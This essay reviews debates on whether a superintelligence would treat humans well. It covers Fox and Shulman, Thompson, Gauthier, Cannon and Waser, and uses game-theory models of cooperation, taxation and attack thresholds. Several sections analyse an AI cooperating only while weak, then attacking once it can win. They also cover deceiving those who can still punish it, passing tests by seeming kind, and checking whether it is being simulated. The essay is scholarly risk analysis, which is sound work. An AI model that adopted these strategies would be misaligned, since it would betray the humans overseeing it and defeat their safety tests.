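In a 2010 conference paper, Fox and Shulman doubted that self-interest, a lasting disposition to cooperate, or concern for humans for their own sake would make a superintelligence benevolent unless it was deliberately designed to be.

### What cooperation is worth to the stronger side

People often cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misbehaviour. In a LessWrong encyclopaedia article, Fox and other editors argue that these motives would make an AGI benevolent only while humans had roughly equal power, because a much more intelligent machine would not care about any reward or punishment that humans could deliver.

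The repeated prisoner's dilemma makes this more exact. When equals play, cheating ends in mutual defection, which brings each of them 1 point per round. Suppose instead that the stronger side earns *x* points per round after the weaker side stops cooperating. It may earn more than 1 because it can manage without help, or because it can simply take what it wants. Cooperating for ever is still worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is now worth 5 + *x*δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

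δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − *x*).

| Points per round after the breakdown (*x*) | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 1 (equals) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | None below 1 |

Once *x* reaches 3, the stronger side does as well without the weaker side as with it, so it gains the 2 extra points from cheating and loses nothing later. The formula doesn't include the weaker side's losses, so the machine's calculation would be the same even if humans lost everything in the breakdown.

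The model also suggests that cooperation depends more on how much the stronger side needs the weaker one than on whether they have roughly equal power. A king with only one doctor has good reason to keep him alive, even if he could easily have him killed. A superintelligence that relied on humans to run its chip factories would be in a similar position until robots could run them.

Cannon reports that Fox's talk used the example of how humans treat animals, particularly horses. A horse can kick or refuse to move, but it can't find out what its owner is planning or organise a strike with other horses. Owners fed and stabled horses because they needed their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over most of their jobs. Engines had raised the owners' *x*, although the horses had not broken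 any agreement.

Hume had described the same situation in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would have no property rights against us. In his view, justice exists because it is useful among people who are roughly equal. He added that Europeans had thought themselves just as superior to the native peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

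If Hume is right, humans facing a superintelligence could not appeal to justice and would have to hope for gentle treatment. Hume could expect some gentleness from people because he believed they naturally feel sympathy, but a machine would have sympathy only if something had put it there.

### Whether a ruler would tax instead of rob

A condition of the same form appears in a much more hopeful argument. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a machine that wants zinc to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish. If it takes all the zinc people have, it earns *S* in that round. People then have little reason to produce more, so it earns only *s* in each later round. If it takes just part of their output each time, as a tax, it earns *T* per round. Taxing is at least as good as robbing when

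δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 5, *T* = 3 and *s* = *x*, this is the earlier condition. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet it, because a machine that can back itself up has no natural lifespan and so should be patient. It would behave as "a rational autocrat" and protect its source of income.

The 3 points mean something different here, however, because in the prisoner's dilemma they come from an exchange that benefits both sides. Thompson's untouchable machine never trades in the repeated game, since it gains more by taxing people than by buying from them. He applies the same logic to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, education and healthcare only to the extent that they raised output. People might survive under such a machine, but few would call it benevolent.

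Thompson also considers two kinds of bargaining power that people might have left. If several machines each control a territory, people can move to the one that takes least, so each machine has to limit how much it takes. If a machine has only one chance to rob people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. In his model, the machine will pay if the goods, discounted for the wait, are worth at least as much as it would get by ignoring people. For example, if the goods are worth 100 and ignoring people is worth 60, it pays when its discount factor is at least 0.6.

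He concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is impatient. This is fair for a machine that wants what people will make in future, but it assumes that robbing them lowers the machine's later income. If the machine could seize the mines and work them with its own robots, *s* could be larger than *T*, and a patient machine would have even more reason to rob immediately. People also can't deter the machine by refusing to work if it wants the land they occupy.

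Thompson does discuss a machine that doesn't rely on human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to pay it to limit accidental harm such as pollution. But it may still want people's land and energy.

### Cooperating while weak

In a separate paper, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered AI systems that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He thought Omohundro's drives were less threatening in these systems than in very powerful ones, both because they are less likely to win and because that gives them less motive to fight when they could cooperate.

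Suppose winning is worth *W* to the AI, losing is worth *L*, and cooperating is worth *C*. If its chance of winning is *p*, it gains by attacking only when *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*, that is, when

*p* > (*C* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*).

With *W* at 100 and *L* at 0, the threshold depends on how much the AI gets from cooperating:

| AI system | Value of cooperating | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
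|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, offered little | 20 | 20% |
| Ambitious, offered a good deal | 60 | 60% |
| Easily satisfied | 95 | 95% |

Shulman suggested two measures for people who cannot make AI reliably safe. They could build systems whose demands can be met with few resources, and they could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Both measures raise the threshold, which helps against an AI that might lose. But an AI sure of victory will pass any threshold below 100%, so people would be safe from it only if they gave it everything it could get by winning. Even modest wants may not be enough, since an AI that wants only a small, fixed amount of something could still seize more resources to make sure of keeping it.

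An AI's chance of winning may also improve. Suppose the AI that gets 60 from cooperating has a 30% chance of winning this year and expects a 90% chance next year. It should cooperate this year and attack next year. Until then it will behave exactly like an AI that never means to attack, so when a system's power is growing, a long record of good conduct is only weak evidence that it will keep cooperating.

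If both sides know when the machine will stop needing humans, that date works like the known last round of a repeated game, and backward induction can undo cooperation from the start. Uncertainty about the date would help sustain cooperation.

An AI's growing power could also lead humans to attack first. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper about AI with broadly human capabilities, lists shifts in power as a likely cause of conflict, because the side that is gaining strength can't credibly promise to keep a bargain. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of that, and the AI's chance of winning is again 30% this year and 90% next year. If they fight now, humans expect 70% of the remaining 80, or 56, and the AI expects 24. If humans wait a year, they expect only 8 from fighting. Both sides would do better now under a permanent agreement that gave humans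 60 and the AI 40, but next year the AI could break it. Humans who expected that would attack first, even if the AI meant to keep its word, because it couldn't prove that it would.

### Dispositions that outlast their usefulness

An AI could avoid that war by giving itself a lasting disposition to treat humans well and letting them verify it. The philosopher David Gauthier defended dispositions of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that self-interested people do best as "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, even when they could gain by cheating. Others can partly tell who has this disposition, and they offer such people deals they wouldn't offer a cheat.

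The earlier payoffs show when this works. Suppose humans cooperate only with a machine that seems trustworthy. They recognise a trustworthy machine with probability *p*, and an untrustworthy one fools them with probability *q*. Whenever they refuse to cooperate, the machine earns *x*. A trustworthy machine can expect 3*p* + *x*(1 − *p*), and a pretender 5*q* + *x*(1 − *q*), so being trustworthy pays better when

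*p*(3 − *x*) > *q*(5 − *x*).

When *x* is 1, being trustworthy is the machine's better option only if humans recognise trustworthy machines more than twice as often as pretenders fool them. When *x* is 2, the ratio has to be more than three to one. When *x* is 3, being trustworthy can't be the better option even if humans never make a mistake, because the machine no longer gains from their trust. A superintelligence would probably be very good at pretending, which would make *q* large.

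A disposition that the machine adopts while weak could still protect humans later, provided the machine can't remove it. Whether a selfish machine would adopt it depends on how long the machine expects to stay weak. Suppose that in each of the next *k* rounds it earns 3 points with human cooperation and 1 without, and that in every round afterwards it could earn 5 by taking what it wants. Humans will cooperate only if it binds itself permanently. It would then earn 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Staying free is worth (1 + 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ), so the machine should bind itself when δᵏ is at most 1/2.

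With a discount factor of 0.9, that means the machine must stay weak for at least 7 rounds, and with 0.99, at least 69. A patient machine is less willing to make the commitment because it cares more about what it will give up later. If humans want such a commitment, they need to ask for it early and be able to hold back the machine's growth for a long time.

Gauthier also worked out what bargain rational people would reach. Each side starts from what it could get alone, and they share the gain from working together. If a machine could produce 100 units alone, humans could produce 10, and together they could produce 130, they gain 20 units by cooperating. Splitting that gain equally gives the machine 110 and humans 20. But if the machine first seizes the humans' mines, so that it could produce 108 alone and they could produce only 2, the same rule gives it 118 and them 12. If it could produce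 all 130 without them, there would be no gain to share. Gauthier accepted that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit, and humans with nothing to contribute would seem to be in the same position.

He did exclude the seizure, because in his theory nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that person. His main reason was that people who accept a deal under force will stop keeping it when the force ends. He told a story of masters who free their slaves to avoid the effort of coercing them and expect them to carry on serving, but the freed slaves see no reason to. Human masters therefore have a reason to offer fair terms, since coercion takes effort and they need the work. But a superintelligence might be able to coerce humans with very little effort, or have no use for their service.

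Some machines might start out with human dispositions instead of having to adopt them. In *AI Risk*, Fox mentions a bet with Hanson about whether AI, if it takes over the world, would do so as a society of human emulations (minds copied from human brains) or as AGI that engineers design from scratch. Emulations would begin with whatever sympathy the original people had. That would make them less alien, though people have treated one another very badly when they had the power to.

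### Caring about humans for their own sake

People who first behave well because it benefits them sometimes come to value other people's welfare in itself. Fox and the other editors of the LessWrong article credit Kant with describing this change, but think a powerful AGI is unlikely to undergo it. Like Omohundro's chess robot, such a machine would protect its goals. An AGI that helps miners only to get zinc has reason to avoid coming to care about the miners themselves, since it might then help them even when it would get no zinc.

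The machine would therefore have to care about humans from the beginning, and Fox argued in his talk that this won't happen by accident. Cannon reports that Fox used two cases to illustrate the risk of relying on a machine's own goals. A machine with a simple goal could use up what humans value. A machine with a complex goal might aim for any of a vast number of arrangements of the universe's atoms, and humans can survive in only a narrow range of them.

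The comparison with atoms is limited because developers don't choose goals at random from everything possible. Engineers build aeroplanes even though most possible arrangements of metal don't fly. So the argument supports Fox's conclusion that people should work carefully to engineer benevolence, but it doesn't show that this work would fail.

### Cannon's answers

Cannon agreed with that conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. On horses, he pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement and suggested that Fox wasn't considering the treatment of animals broadly enough. He has a point, since many people object to cruelty towards animals that can neither reward nor punish them, and a horse kept for company today may well live better than one that pulled a cab in 1900.

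However, animal rights campaigners care about animals for the animals' sake, not because they fear them or hope to benefit from them. This is final benevolence, so the movement doesn't show that instrumental benevolence can outlast usefulness. It is evidence that some members of a sympathetic species will extend their sympathy to the powerless. Even among humans the results are mixed, since people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. If a superintelligence treated humans as humanity on the whole treats animals, a movement to improve that treatment would not reassure most people.

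Cannon also objected to a claim he attributed to Fox, that a superintelligence would not learn to adjust its goal towards benevolence because it would lack the contradictory goals that cause many humans to change over time. He called this position weak, arguing that natural minds and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. He also doubted that an inflexible intelligence would qualify as superintelligence.

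A chess program can switch from attack to defence and still play to win, so a superintelligence could be extremely flexible about means while keeping its final goal. Cannon more plausibly doubts that a real machine would have one tidy goal. Engineers might well build a superintelligence with several conflicting goals, and the balance between them could shift as it learned. That would show that its goals can change, but the change would favour humans only if concern for humans were already among those goals or something pushed the machine towards it.

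Cannon also warned against confusing general benevolence with human survival, since a superintelligence might be kind to most minds and still let humanity disappear. This distinction makes his hope easier to defend, but it also means that humans would gain less from it than they might suppose, even if he is right.

### Waser's direct reply

Waser answered Fox and Shulman in *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*, published in the proceedings of the 2011 IACAP conference on computing and philosophy. He proposed that a machine should commit in advance to universal cooperation. It would play TIT FOR TAT and help punish agents that don't follow the same strategy, even if doing so left it somewhat worse off.

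His best argument for this concerns reputation. If an agent has a verifiable history of being trustworthy when nobody directly forced it to be, others can use fewer resources to defend themselves against it and can give it some of what they save. Treating powerless humans well might supply that history. Suppose a neighbouring AI uses 40 units of resources a year to guard against a machine it distrusts, but would use only 5 if it trusted the machine. If it gives the machine half of the 35 units it saves, being trusted is worth 17.5 units a year to the machine. Sparing humans would then benefit the machine even if they produced nothing, as long as it would gain less than 17.5 units a year by taking their resources.

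This extends the two-player model, because humans could matter to the machine through what a third party learns from how it treats them. But kindness is a convincing signal only if untrustworthy machines wouldn't find it worth copying. If sparing humans requires very little sacrifice, any selfish machine would do it for its reputation, and its neighbours would learn almost nothing. The neighbours might also care more about how it treats other AIs, or prefer to read its code.

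Waser then turned to AIXI, which Fox and Shulman had cited as evidence that intelligence is independent of values. AIXI is the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Roughly, it considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it in full. AIXI can pursue any reward it is given, so its intelligence doesn't lead it to prefer human welfare.

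Waser replied that values are only rules of thumb for reaching goals, and that AIXI doesn't need them because it already knows what is optimal. He said it would use the advantages of benevolent behaviour wherever possible, "even with eventually malevolent goals". He conceded most of Fox and Shulman's argument with that phrase. They can agree that AIXI would cooperate whenever cooperation helped it, but they were asking what happens afterwards, and a machine with eventually malevolent goals would stop cooperating.

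Waser also objected to Fox and Shulman's warning that a system which generalises benevolence may equally generalise deception. He thought this amounted to claiming that greater intelligence does not reduce overgeneralisation, the habit of applying a lesson where it doesn't belong. But deceiving whoever can still punish it works for a selfish machine, so learning to do so is not overgeneralising. With more intelligence, the machine would learn more precisely when to deceive. A machine trained to be kind and one trained to seem kind could pass the same tests while both were weak.

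Waser accepted Fox and Shulman's point that a machine will lock in and defend goals that don't refer to themselves, and he used it against Yudkowsky. He considered it a very strong argument against building a machine that protects its goals, especially since humans change their goals on reflection and one conception of morality seems to require it. He was right to worry about locking in a mistake. But if goals do lock in, a machine that starts with the wrong ones will keep them, which supports Fox and Shulman's view that designers can't leave benevolence to develop by itself.

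### The chance of meeting something stronger

Waser had another reply, which doesn't require humans to be useful to anybody. An agent that destroys "interesting or useful entities" may later meet more powerful benevolent agents, and even the strongest machine on Earth can't be sure that it won't. Waser thought these agents would probably make it spend time and resources helping others, as reparation and punishment, and charge it for enforcement.

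The risk wouldn't have to be large. Yudkowsky's machine around the Sun would lose only about 1 part in 2.2 billion of its energy by sparing Earth's sunlight. Suppose it believes that a stronger agent might one day take everything from it for having destroyed humanity. If it values the future as much as the present, it should spare the sunlight whenever it puts the chance of this above that fraction. It would have to be remarkably confident to put the chance any lower.

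But the machine would also have to consider stronger agents with other preferences. One might punish it for leaving humans alive, or reward it for having as much energy as possible to trade. Its decision would therefore depend on the difference between the chance that sparing humans helps it and the chance that doing so hurts it. That difference may favour humans, because a civilisation that evolved through cooperation might object to the destruction of another, and it is harder to imagine why one would object to an undisturbed planet. Still, nobody knows what such agents would want, and when the chances are this small, a slight change in the guesses can reverse the result.

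Leaving humans free would also mean giving up more than sunlight. Until the machine has spread beyond Earth, it would need Earth's mines, power stations and land, and free humans might build a rival. The machine may also give little weight to a distant punishment. If it discounted the future by only 0.01% a year, a penalty a million years away would count for almost nothing. And it could prepare for an inspection with far fewer resources than a free humanity would need, for instance by keeping a few thousand people, or enough genetic material and records to recreate them.

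The stronger agents could also be humans. A machine that suspected it was in one of Chalmers's virtual worlds would have a very good reason to treat the humans around it well, because the people running the simulation might be able to switch it off. This could make testing safer, but the machine would be cooperating because it might still be the weaker party, and it would have a strong interest in finding out whether it was.
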